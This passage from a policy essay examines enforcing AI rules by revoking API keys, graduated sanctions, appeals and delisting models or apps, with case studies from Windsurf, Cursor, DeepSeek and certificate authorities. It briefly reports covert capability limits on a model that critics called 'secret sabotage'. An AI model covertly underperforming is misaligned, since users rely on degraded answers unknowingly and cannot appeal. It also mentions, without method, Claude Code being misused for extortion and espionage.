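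These objections would matter more in a public enforcement regime. A company can choose its partners for commercial reasons, but if a law made verified status a condition of access, rejected applicants would need to know the criteria. Independent researchers without a well-known employer are probably the most likely to fail an informal test of trustworthiness, and they find many of the flaws that the tier exists to fix.

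Tiers also concentrate risk in the most trusted accounts. A trusted security company's credentials are more useful to a thief than a school app's, because they give access to more dangerous capabilities and because requests that would look suspicious from the school app look normal from the security company. Customers in the upper tiers therefore need stronger credentials and monitoring by someone who can tell their ordinary work from misuse.

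### Why a flag alone should not revoke a key

Developers find most misuse with automatic detectors, which flag accounts for suspicious text or unusual patterns of use. It would be a mistake to cancel a key automatically after every flag, even though this would be simple to set up, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are abusers. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 950 abusers and 4,995 innocent customers, so only 16% of the 5,945 flagged customers are abusers. If the developer automatically revoked the keys of everyone flagged, it would cut off about five innocent customers for every abuser.

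This happens because abusers are rare, and it is hard to avoid even with a very good detector. For 90% of the flags to be correct while catching the same share of abusers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 innocent customers, compared with one in 200 here.

The problem can be worse among verified specialists, because their legitimate work looks like abuse. Suppose a tier of 10,000 security companies includes five abusers, and a detector again catches 95% of abusers but wrongly flags 5% of the other companies. It would flag about 500 innocent companies and nearly all five abusers, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

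Automatic cut-offs can still be worthwhile if the potential harm is large enough. In the example with a million customers, there are about 5.3 false flags for each correct one. Cutting off everyone the detector flags therefore does more good than harm only if stopping one abuser prevents more than 5.3 times the damage a wrongful cut-off does to an average customer. Stopping someone from getting help with a biological weapon would easily meet that threshold, but stopping a spammer probably wouldn't. Even for biological weapons, though, suspending the account while someone examines it would prevent nearly as much damage as closing it and harm innocent customers much less.

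A second check would greatly reduce the number of innocent customers who lose access. Suppose reviewers examine all 5,945 flagged accounts, confirm 90% of the real abusers and wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent customers. They would uphold 855 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so almost 90% of the customers they cut off would be abusers. They would also mistakenly clear 95 abusers, in addition to the 50 that the detector missed.

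The second check has to rely on different evidence from the first. If one filter flagged a security researcher's exploit code, another filter given the same text would probably flag it too. A reviewer can instead look at the account's age, the owning company's business and the customer's explanation.

If the detector ran monthly and made mistakes at random, it would wrongly flag almost 6% of innocent customers (about 58,000) at least once in a year. But it would probably flag many of the same customers repeatedly, such as security firms and biology laboratories. A rule that closed accounts after three flags would affect them most, so only flags that a reviewer has confirmed should count towards a heavier sanction.

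### A graduated response

Most flags call for something milder than revocation. Anthropic's policy of throttling, suspending and then terminating accounts already works this way. A fuller version might look like this:

| Response | What changes for the customer | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing stops working. The developer explains which rule the activity seems to break. | A minor breach, or one that the customer may not know about |
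| Rate limit | Requests above a lower ceiling fail. | An unexplained jump in volume |
| Loss of one capability | The server refuses one model, feature or kind of request. | Misuse confined to that capability |
| Suspension | All requests fail for a limited time, but the developer keeps the customer's data. | Possible serious harm that someone still has to investigate |
| Revocation | The developer closes the account, cancels every key and refuses new applications. | Serious or repeated abuse that a reviewer has confirmed |
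| Appeal | A different reviewer examines the case and can restore access. | Any restriction that the customer disputes |

If a stranger were using the mathematics firm's leaked key, the provider should cancel that key, tell the firm and let it create a new one. The stranger would lose access immediately, and the firm could restore its service within minutes. Closing the whole account would stop the stranger no faster and would also shut down the school app.

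A rate limit works well against people who need a lot of answers, such as a rival collecting them to train its own model. It does little against someone planning a crime who needs only ten, since even the limit Ansari recorded for Anthropic's lowest tier allows 72,000 requests a day.

Removing one capability is more precise than revoking a key, but the developer has to tell the customer about it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew covert limits on the capabilities of its Claude Fable 5 model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A customer who doesn't know about a restriction can't appeal against it. Worse, the customer may rely on poor answers, believing they are the best the model can produce.

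A developer can disclose a restriction while keeping the detection method secret. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since an abuser who learns exactly which words triggered a filter can avoid them next time. A notice such as "We have turned off code execution on your account because of activity on 3 May" gives an innocent customer something to investigate and tells an abuser fairly little.

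Developers don't have to apply these responses in order. If someone appears to be building a biological weapon, the developer should suspend the account at once, without first giving a warning and two weeks to reply, and review the case afterwards. The review should have a deadline so that a temporary suspension doesn't become permanent by default.

### How long access lasts after the decision

Once someone has decided to revoke access, the servers need time to act on it. The longest possible delay is:

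time to pass on the decision + the shorter of token lifetime and revocation-list refresh + time for running jobs to finish

A revocation list names unexpired credentials that servers should refuse. The customer can't send new requests once either the token has expired or the servers have received the updated list, so the formula uses the shorter of those two times. It assumes that the sign-in service has stopped issuing new tokens to the customer.

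Suppose passing on the decision to revoke access takes 10 minutes, servers refresh their list of revoked tokens every 5 minutes, and jobs already running need up to 30 minutes to finish. The customer could then keep using the model for up to 10 + 5 + 30 = 45 minutes. If the servers don't check a list, a token that lasts 60 minutes works until it expires, and the delay could reach 10 + 60 + 30 = 100 minutes.

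A static key has no expiry date, so revoking it works only if the servers look it up or check it against a list. A reseller that never updated its records would keep serving a customer whose access had been revoked indefinitely. Where several companies sell the same model, the customer can keep using it until all of them have revoked access.

Jobs still running when a key is revoked can easily become the largest part of the delay. An AI agent may work for hours on a single instruction, and developers sell discounted batch processing that can take up to 24 hours. If the servers let a 24-hour batch finish, the delay would grow from 45 minutes to more than a day. If they stopped all jobs as soon as the revocation reached them, the delay would fall to 15 minutes, but an innocent customer might lose a day's work, and an agent might stop halfway through moving a company's files. The order should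 specify whether to stop running jobs, which is right for a suspected cyberattack but excessive for an unpaid bill.

The servers also need a rule for when the list is unavailable. The web has had this problem for decades. A company called a certificate authority issues each website's certificate and can revoke it if someone steals the website's secret key. Browsers were supposed to check for revocation by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by asking the authority about the website's certificate.

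But the authorities' servers were sometimes slow or unreachable, and browser makers didn't want websites to stop working when that happened. So browsers commonly accepted a certificate if they got no answer, which engineers call failing open. An attacker who controlled the victim's internet connection could block the check and keep using the stolen certificate. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, and Chrome largely gave up such checks.

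Browser makers later began sending compact lists of revoked certificates in advance. The industry also shortened the life of certificates, so that a stolen one would expire sooner even if nobody checked whether it had been revoked. The maximum fell from more than three years in 2015 to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026, and it's due to fall to 47 days in 2029. The industry's rules now let certificate authorities omit revocation information from certificates that last a week or less.

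Short-lived tokens offer the same protection for APIs. In the example above, failing open would give a revoked customer at most 55 extra minutes of access, because the token would expire anyway. With a static key, the customer would keep access for as long as the list was unavailable.

The alternative is to fail closed, refusing every customer until the list is available again. An outage at one office could then disconnect hospitals and schools that have done nothing wrong, and anyone who wanted to disrupt AI services would know what to attack. It seems sensible to fail closed only for the most dangerous capabilities, where a few hours without service would do less harm than a few hours of misuse. Short-lived tokens carry some of the same risk, since customers can't renew them while the sign-in service is down, but tokens that last an hour give engineers some time to repair it.

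### Appeals and reinstatement

A customer who loses access by mistake needs a way to regain it. The notice should identify the account, the rule, the kind of activity and its date, and explain how to appeal. The mathematics firm could then search its records, see that the offending requests came from an unfamiliar computer, and find its key in code that an employee had published.

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal against a key's revocation, and the deadline should depend on what the customer stands to lose. A researcher running an experiment can perhaps wait a week. A company whose only product relies on the model may need an answer the same day, or access with tighter limits while it waits.

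Reviewing appeals takes a lot of staff. If half of the 4,995 innocent customers in the example appealed, and each appeal took 30 minutes, reviewers would need about 1,250 hours, or roughly eight people working full time for a month. Developers save money by making appeals slow or difficult, so a regulator that relies on developers to enforce its rules should probably set a deadline for decisions and require them to publish how many appeals succeed.

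When a developer reinstates a customer whose key it revoked by mistake, it should issue new credentials, especially if the old key was stolen. It should also restore the customer's previous tier and limits, and delete the mistaken flag so that it doesn't count against the customer later. While the key is revoked, the developer should keep the customer's files and fine-tuned models. If other companies acted on the same decision, each must learn that it was wrong and update its list before service can resume everywhere.

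### Revocations so far

Developers regularly close accounts for misuse and describe some of the cases in threat reports. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began publishing these reports in February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had automated most of a spying operation against about 30 targets.

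In the spying case, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. Finding accounts can therefore take far longer than switching them off (45 minutes in the earlier example). Advance notice would have made no sense in any of these cases, because the attackers would have used the time to copy their work and prepare new accounts. But the reports come from the companies themselves and mostly describe successes, so they are poor evidence of how often developers ban innocent customers.

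In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its Claude 3.x models from Windsurf, the maker of a programming tool. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf's account of the dispute, says that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice and cut off nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly. Windsurf didn't have enough capacity from other companies that hosted the models, so it removed direct access to them for users on free plans and trials, and offered a discount on a Google model as a substitute.

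Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude for commercial reasons, just after news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model.

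Two weeks later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude, this time for a breach of its terms, which bar customers from using its service to build a competing product (WIRED, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that they used it to test the new model, and that OpenAI defended its access, saying it was for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

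This case was partly rule enforcement and partly commercial rivalry. Anthropic cited a specific rule and a specific breach, but the rule protects its business, and nobody suggested that OpenAI's engineers had endangered the public. Anthropic sensibly kept access open for safety tests. A public regime should make the same exception, because otherwise a company could discourage rivals from examining its models by threatening to cut them off.

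OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, another programming tool. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, which was the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but wouldn't receive any new ones.

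OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of wrongdoing. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, so it had to decide before it could see how Cursor would behave under SpaceX.

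Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic (quoted in The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). Losing one of several suppliers is manageable, but the mathematics firm would be in much more trouble because it depends on a single model.

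The cut-off would also have left a large gap, because Cursor's users could still enter keys from their own OpenAI accounts in its settings, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). The chat and agent features would keep working, but autocomplete, background agents and several other functions would not. Windsurf's users had a similar option. This was considerate to programmers and is acceptable if the aim is only to end a contract. But a regulator that wanted to keep a dangerous capability out of an app would have to ban all requests that pass through the app, including those made with users' own keys.

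OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the 12 November cutoff without naming a new date, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face*, from the French technology site Clubic. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the newer GPT-6 family. That family included Astra, the model whose use OpenAI had said in August it needed to control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams.

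Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output, but that the companies didn't disclose the financial terms. Clubic adds that the protections remain vague and that OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind. It also relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing capacity.

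The threat of a cut-off may well have persuaded SpaceX to accept stricter terms, as a sanction should, but it's equally possible that both sides found a better deal. Because outsiders can't tell which happened, private cut-offs are an awkward basis for public enforcement. Competitors may also wonder, perhaps with competition law in mind, whether a developer is protecting the public or its own market. A regulator could reduce that suspicion by requiring developers to record why they cut off each large business customer and on what conditions they later restored access.

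## Delisting models, apps and companies

Delisting depends on other companies refusing to offer or use a product, whereas revoking a key blocks one customer from the developer's own servers. A cloud platform removes the model from its catalogue, an app store stops distributing the app, and businesses that built products on the model have to find another. The delisted model may still be running on its developer's servers and available to anyone who can reach it.

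Delisting is slower than revocation and leaves more gaps because it depends on many companies acting on one decision. But it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. An authority that expects a developer to obey can order it to switch a model off, so delisting is more useful against a developer that refuses, or one with no office or money in the country.

### From the registry to the last user

Suppose a foreign developer supplies the model behind the mathematics helper and ignores a regulator's order to withdraw it. The regulator then changes the model's status in the registry to "withdrawn". The entry should give the exact version, the reason, the date after which nobody may sell the model to new customers, and a later date by which existing customers must stop using it.

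The regulator would notify cloud platforms and marketplaces first, because a few of them serve many customers. They can hide the model and turn away new customers the same day. A platform that runs its own copy of the model can also stop answering requests when the second date arrives, so its customers lose all access to it. A reseller that only forwards requests to the developer can block access only through its own service.

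App stores have a harder job because they identify apps by name and publisher and often can't tell which model an app uses. A register that links apps to models, like China's, would let them contact only the relevant publishers instead of having to ask every publisher.

Deployers usually need the most time. Changing the model's name in the mathematics firm's code might take minutes, but the firm also has to rewrite its templates and check that the new model marks fractions correctly. The firm can then move every pupil at once if the app sends questions through the firm's server. If the app calls the model directly from pupils' phones, each old copy will keep calling the withdrawn model until the pupil installs an update.

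The second date should therefore depend on why the regulator delisted the model. If the model gives real help with a biological weapon, a deadline of hours makes sense even though some products will break. If the developer only failed to update its paperwork, three months would be reasonable.

### Making customers responsible

Deployers have little reason to switch if nobody penalises them for staying. McKernon and colleagues would make deployers' duty to use only registered models the main way to enforce the registry, with fines on developers as a secondary measure. They offer three precedents. Banks must verify their customers' identities and sources of money. US pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote the prescription before they dispense a controlled drug. And E-Verify, a US government system, lets employers check whether a new employee may work in the country.

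Delisting is attractive because customers do the checking, so the government needs few inspectors. McKernon and colleagues point to the US tax authority, whose enforcement is limited by its budget for auditors.

Fines for customers would rise with the size of the business and the seriousness of the breach. Individuals and minor offenders would pay a fixed sum or a small percentage of turnover, while large organisations could be fined a substantial percentage of annual turnover. The duty could start 6–12 months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about it.

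McKernon and colleagues accept that the duty would work best between businesses, and that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would waste public money. Companies that make phones, search engines and software would have more to lose, so they would demand that the developer guarantee its model is registered or doesn't need to be. This seems right, but it means the duty would do little about people who go straight to a foreign developer's website.

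Developers could show the public an official registration stamp in their products and advertising. McKernon and colleagues compare it to the padlock that browsers show beside a website's address. But Google dropped the padlock from Chrome in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants understood precisely what it meant. Many people thought it meant a website was trustworthy, when it showed only that the connection was secure. People could just as easily mistake a registration stamp for a safety certificate, although the registry wouldn't require a model to pass any test.

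E-Verify is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Westat, a research company that evaluated the system for the US government, estimated in 2009 that it cleared about half of the unauthorised workers employers checked, mainly because those workers used someone else's identity. A seller could similarly give an unregistered model the name of a registered one.

### What a deployer can actually verify

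The mathematics firm can look up a model's status in the registry by name and check the developer's certificate to confirm that it's dealing with the right company. Answers usually include a model's name, but that name is just text supplied by the seller's server. The firm never sees the weights, so it can't confirm that the named model wrote the answer.

It could test the model by sending a fixed set of questions many times and comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University did this with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. The cause may have been innocent, since hosts often compress a model to save money. But the test requires a trusted copy, and if a model's weights are secret, only the developer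 and its partners have one.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. The duty would apply only to models above the registry's thresholds, so a model might be missing because it's small or because its developer broke the law. To tell which, the firm would need to know the training compute, which an evasive developer has a strong incentive not to disclose. The registry could solve this by listing exempt models too, but that would mean more paperwork for small developers.

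These problems grow when there are several suppliers between the customer and the model. The mathematics firm might buy a tutoring service from a software company that uses a routing service to pick the cheapest suitable model for each question. The routing service might buy access from a reseller, which buys it from a cloud platform. If each of these four suppliers has a 90% chance of passing on correct information about the model, and their mistakes are independent, the firm has only about a 66% chance of receiving it (0.9⁴). If each takes two working days to pass on notice of a withdrawal, the firm learns of it after eight working days.

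One remedy would be for the company running the model to digitally sign each answer together with the model's identifier, and for every supplier to pass the signature on. The firm's server could then look up the identifier in the status record without trusting anyone in between. Suppliers might object, because customers would learn from the signature whom to buy from directly, and because it would no longer match if a supplier edited the answer. The signature would also be worthless if the company running the model lied, but there would be only one company to inspect instead of five.

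Until something like this exists, it would be unfair to fine a small deployer for a false statement made four suppliers away. The heaviest liability should fall on the company that buys from the model's host, since it knows whom it's paying. Companies further down the supply chain could meet their duty by keeping a written guarantee from their supplier and switching promptly once they learn of a withdrawal.

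### App stores in China

On 1 August 2023 Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese App Store, including ChatGAi Plus, the ninth most popular paid iPhone app in the country. Apple told developers, in a notice that the South China Morning Post quoted, that the apps contained illegal content, and urged them to comply with China's rules on deep synthesis, a term that covers AI-generated text, images and sound. Those rules had taken effect in January, and separate rules on generative AI were due to take effect two weeks after the removals.

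According to Gizmodo, Apple told the developer of OpenCat, one of the removed apps, that the app was "associated with ChatGPT", which lacked the necessary permits. Apple removed OpenCat because of the model behind it, which is how delisting a model is supposed to work. The company only had to check whether ChatGPT had a permit, not whether OpenCat had caused any harm.

AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* describes several earlier purges of games by Apple, including one of 44,000 that China said didn't have the right licences. Apple also has unusually strong control over iPhone apps in China, because ordinary users there can install them only from its App Store.

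A source close to the regulators expected the apps' return to "take a long time", according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023). But iFlyTek, whose SparkDesk chatbot was among the removed apps, soon won approval and opened its service to the public in early September. A Chinese developer could obtain the missing permit, but a small app built on ChatGPT could not, because OpenAI didn't offer its service in China. Such an app had to change models or leave the market.

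### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that quickly became popular worldwide. Data protection authorities in several countries objected to how it handled personal data, much of which it stored in China.

Italy acted fastest. Its data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had already removed the app from Italian stores, and claimed that EU data protection law didn't apply to it. According to the Garante's order a day later, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in.

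The order therefore covered more than the app. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority told DeepSeek to stop processing the data of anyone in Italy or face fines and criminal penalties. The stores could enforce the removal of the app, but the authority depended on DeepSeek to comply on its website, and DeepSeek denied being subject to the law.

DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from South Korea's privacy regulator to suspend downloads of its app. Downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who had already installed the app, or who used DeepSeek on a computer, could still use it, and the regulator could only advise them to delete the app or not to enter personal information. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's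 AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January, before the suspension.

The suspension still seems to have achieved its purpose. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for South Korea, and downloads resumed on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after the suspension began. The company wanted new users in South Korea, and the regulator had told it what to fix. The same measure would have been far too weak against an app that endangered its existing users.

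Germany had the least success. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the conditions that Article 46 of the GDPR sets for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. Because it had no office in the EU, any fine would have been hard to collect. On 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content it hosts.

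Both companies refused to block the app. In its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection announced a complaint through the platforms' own appeals procedure under Article 20, possibly followed by an outside dispute settlement. Article 16 gave the stores room to refuse, because a notice only obliges a platform to review the content and decide. The platform risks liability for leaving the content up if a careful company could see that it was illegal "without a detailed legal examination", but deciding whether Chinese law protects German users' data requires such an examination.

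A German Apple-news site's *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre* (2026) raises the possibility of a double standard, since Apple has repeatedly been quick to block apps in China. The criticism has some merit, but Apple had to check for a permit in China, whereas the German regulator asked it to agree with a legal argument. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that notices like the German one could turn app stores into "quasi-judicial arbiters", with an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. A regulator that wants stores to delist something should decide the legal question itself and send them a binding order.

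Even if the regulators had got the app removed from every store, DeepSeek's models would have stayed in use, because the company had published the weights and other firms could host them. That hardly mattered to these regulators, since someone who uses a copy on a server in Frankfurt sends no data to China. But if they had objected to what the model could do, removing the app would have achieved very little.

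### How browsers stop trusting a certificate authority

Browser makers have much more experience of delisting whole companies. Each keeps a list of the certificate authorities it trusts to vouch for websites. If Chrome removes an authority, visitors to websites that use that authority's certificates see a full-page warning. The owners of those websites then have to buy certificates from another authority, although they did nothing wrong.

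Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, with more than 30% of the web's valid certificates by one count in 2015. In March 2017, Google's engineers accused it of failing to supervise the partners that issued certificates in its name. They said the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates, but Symantec disputed this. Google eventually settled on a phased plan, under which Chrome stopped accepting older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, about 19 months after the first announcement.

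That was still too soon for many website owners. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, postponed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert, which replaced many of the certificates.

The browsers acted faster against Entrust, a smaller authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google announced its decision on 27 June 2024, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024). It first planned to reject certificates issued after 31 October, then moved the date to 11 November, 137 days after the announcement. According to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers, Apple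 set its cut-off at 15 November and Mozilla at 30 November.

Chrome rejected only certificates issued after the cut-off. As Google pointed out, a website owner could delay the problem by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off. Certificates could last 398 days at the time, so one issued on 11 November 2024 could work until mid-December 2025, 535 days after the announcement. AI products don't expire on their own, so a delisted model needs a fixed date when existing customers lose access.

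Google also let companies override its decision on their own computers by choosing to trust Entrust directly. An AI regulator could copy this for, say, a hospital that has tested a withdrawn model thoroughly and has no safe replacement yet. The hospital would have to apply, accept responsibility and name a date for switching.

Responding for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said that he was disappointed but that the company understood what had led to the decision and was committed to improving. Entrust kept selling certificates by reselling another authority's, and in 2025 it sold this part of its business to Sectigo, a competitor. Delisting had let Entrust keep its customers after it lost the power to vouch for websites. This was a good result, because the browsers' complaint was about how Entrust issued certificates. A delisted AI developer could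 likewise resell a competitor's model, and a regulator would have to decide in advance whether to allow it.

### The card industry's list of terminated merchants

A shop that wants to accept cards needs a contract with a bank or payment company, called an acquirer. If the acquirer ends the contract for reasons such as fraud, money laundering or too many disputed payments, it must report the shop to MATCH, a database that Mastercard runs. Acquirers must also search MATCH before they sign up a new shop. Entries stay in the database for five years.

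MATCH includes the names of a business's principal owners, so a banned merchant can't escape the list just by setting up a new company. Under Mastercard's rules, an entry is only a reason to investigate, and an acquirer may still accept the merchant. In practice many refuse, because they could lose much more by accepting a bad merchant than by rejecting a good one.

Merchants complain that they learn of an entry only when the next acquirer turns them down, and that entries can be extremely hard to remove. Mastercard doesn't verify what acquirers report, so a merchant generally has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to admit a mistake, often after a dispute between them over money. Some merchants have gone to court. Because the list is confidential, outsiders can't tell how common wrongful entries are, but the procedure gives acquirers little reason to correct them.

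The mechanical threshold for disputed payments can catch a small business. An acquirer has to report a merchant it drops if, in any one month, disputes exceeded 1% of the merchant's Mastercard sales and came to at least $5,000. A furniture shop with 200 sales in a month would meet both conditions if one bad delivery led three customers to dispute sofas costing $2,000 each. If its acquirer then dropped it, the resulting report could keep the shop from accepting cards for years.

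A shared list of banned AI customers would multiply errors in the same way. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed about 100 innocent customers out of a million as violators. If one developer closed their accounts, they could buy from another, but a shared list would cut them off from every seller at once, perhaps for five years. The list would need the same notices and independent appeals as a revoked key, and it should drop minor entries much sooner.

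### When delisting works

Delisting is most effective when a few gatekeepers control nearly all the traffic. Three browser makers could end Entrust's business as a certificate authority because almost everyone uses their software. Google couldn't have done it alone, since Apple's rules prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's list of trusted certificate authorities. A handful of cloud platforms and two app stores hold a similar position for AI products, but people can also visit a developer's website, and resellers are numerous and easy to set up. The regulator may have to ask internet providers or payment companies to close these routes, which carries more risk of blocking something lawful.

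The gatekeepers also need a reason to act. Browser makers lose little when they drop a certificate authority, but Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell its models. A cloud platform is unlikely to delist a company it partly owns unless it faces a penalty for refusing.

Checking also has to be quick and easy. A browser checks a certificate in a fraction of a second, and the user doesn't need to know why an authority is no longer trusted. Apple could check for a Chinese permit almost as easily. A machine-readable status record would give AI companies an equally simple test, as long as they can trust the model's name.

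Finally, customers of a delisted model need another supplier. Website owners could replace an Entrust certificate with a nearly identical one from another authority, sometimes for free. AI models are less interchangeable, and the remaining suppliers may not have enough capacity for everyone. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a single company, it couldn't buy enough capacity elsewhere. If a regulator delisted a model that thousands of products used, their owners would all be looking for capacity in the same week. The regulator should find out how much capacity other suppliers can spare before it sets the deadline, and let schools and hospitals switch first.

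## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government gave customers no time to find another supplier when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Anthropic had released both on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to a small group of security partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, was the same underlying model with strong safeguards added. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting foreign nationals' access to both models, and within hours it had switched them off for everyone.

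According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Those users could still use Anthropic's older models. Commerce had written to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on to other sellers, so a single letter could close access points that Anthropic didn't run. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

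Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately, though one law firm has put the deadline for complying at 90 minutes. The wording of the letter fits Anthropic's account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before any export of the models, in a passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable came back the day after, so De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) counts a 19-day shutdown.

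Enforcement may be slower in other cases. Anthropic is an American company with a lot to lose from defying its government, and it complied even though it publicly called the order a misunderstanding. A developer abroad might have ignored the letter, and nobody could have recalled published weights. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model after a year would probably break many more products.

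### Why Anthropic cut off Americans too

On paper, the order did not restrict Americans. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they are, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. An American engineer could therefore lawfully keep using Fable, while a Canadian colleague in the same office who was not a lawful US resident could not.

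Anthropic had no reliable way to tell users apart by citizenship. An IP address gives only a rough location. Checking the account holder's passport wouldn't have solved the problem either, because an API key doesn't identify the people who use a customer's product.

Anthropic could have kept serving businesses whose users were all American, but very few would have qualified. If 5% of the people who use AI at American companies were foreign nationals, spread at random, a company with 50 users would have about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of having no foreign nationals among them.

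Law firms quickly saw that companies might have to restrict AI access by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to determine the nationality of their AI users. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* described a hypothetical in which global businesses decide which lawyers and staff may use which tools based on citizenship.

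The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controlling access to the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever was worrying the government.

Commerce found a more workable test two weeks later, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he listed them in an annex and included their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 organisations were to regain access, according to Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, citing Reuters.

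A server can easily check a list of approved customers, using the same kind of account permission that developers use for access tiers. If Lutnick had attached such a list to his first letter, many of the organisations using Mythos for defence could have kept their access throughout. The flaw that prompted the order was in Fable's safeguards, and only vetted partners had Mythos before the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

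The breadth of the order may have been deliberate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by switching it off. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. If Transformer is right, the nationality rule was a legal route to a complete shutdown, and it worked. But this was one unnamed official, and a government worried about foreign users would also have readmitted a list of American organisations first.

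### How access became an export

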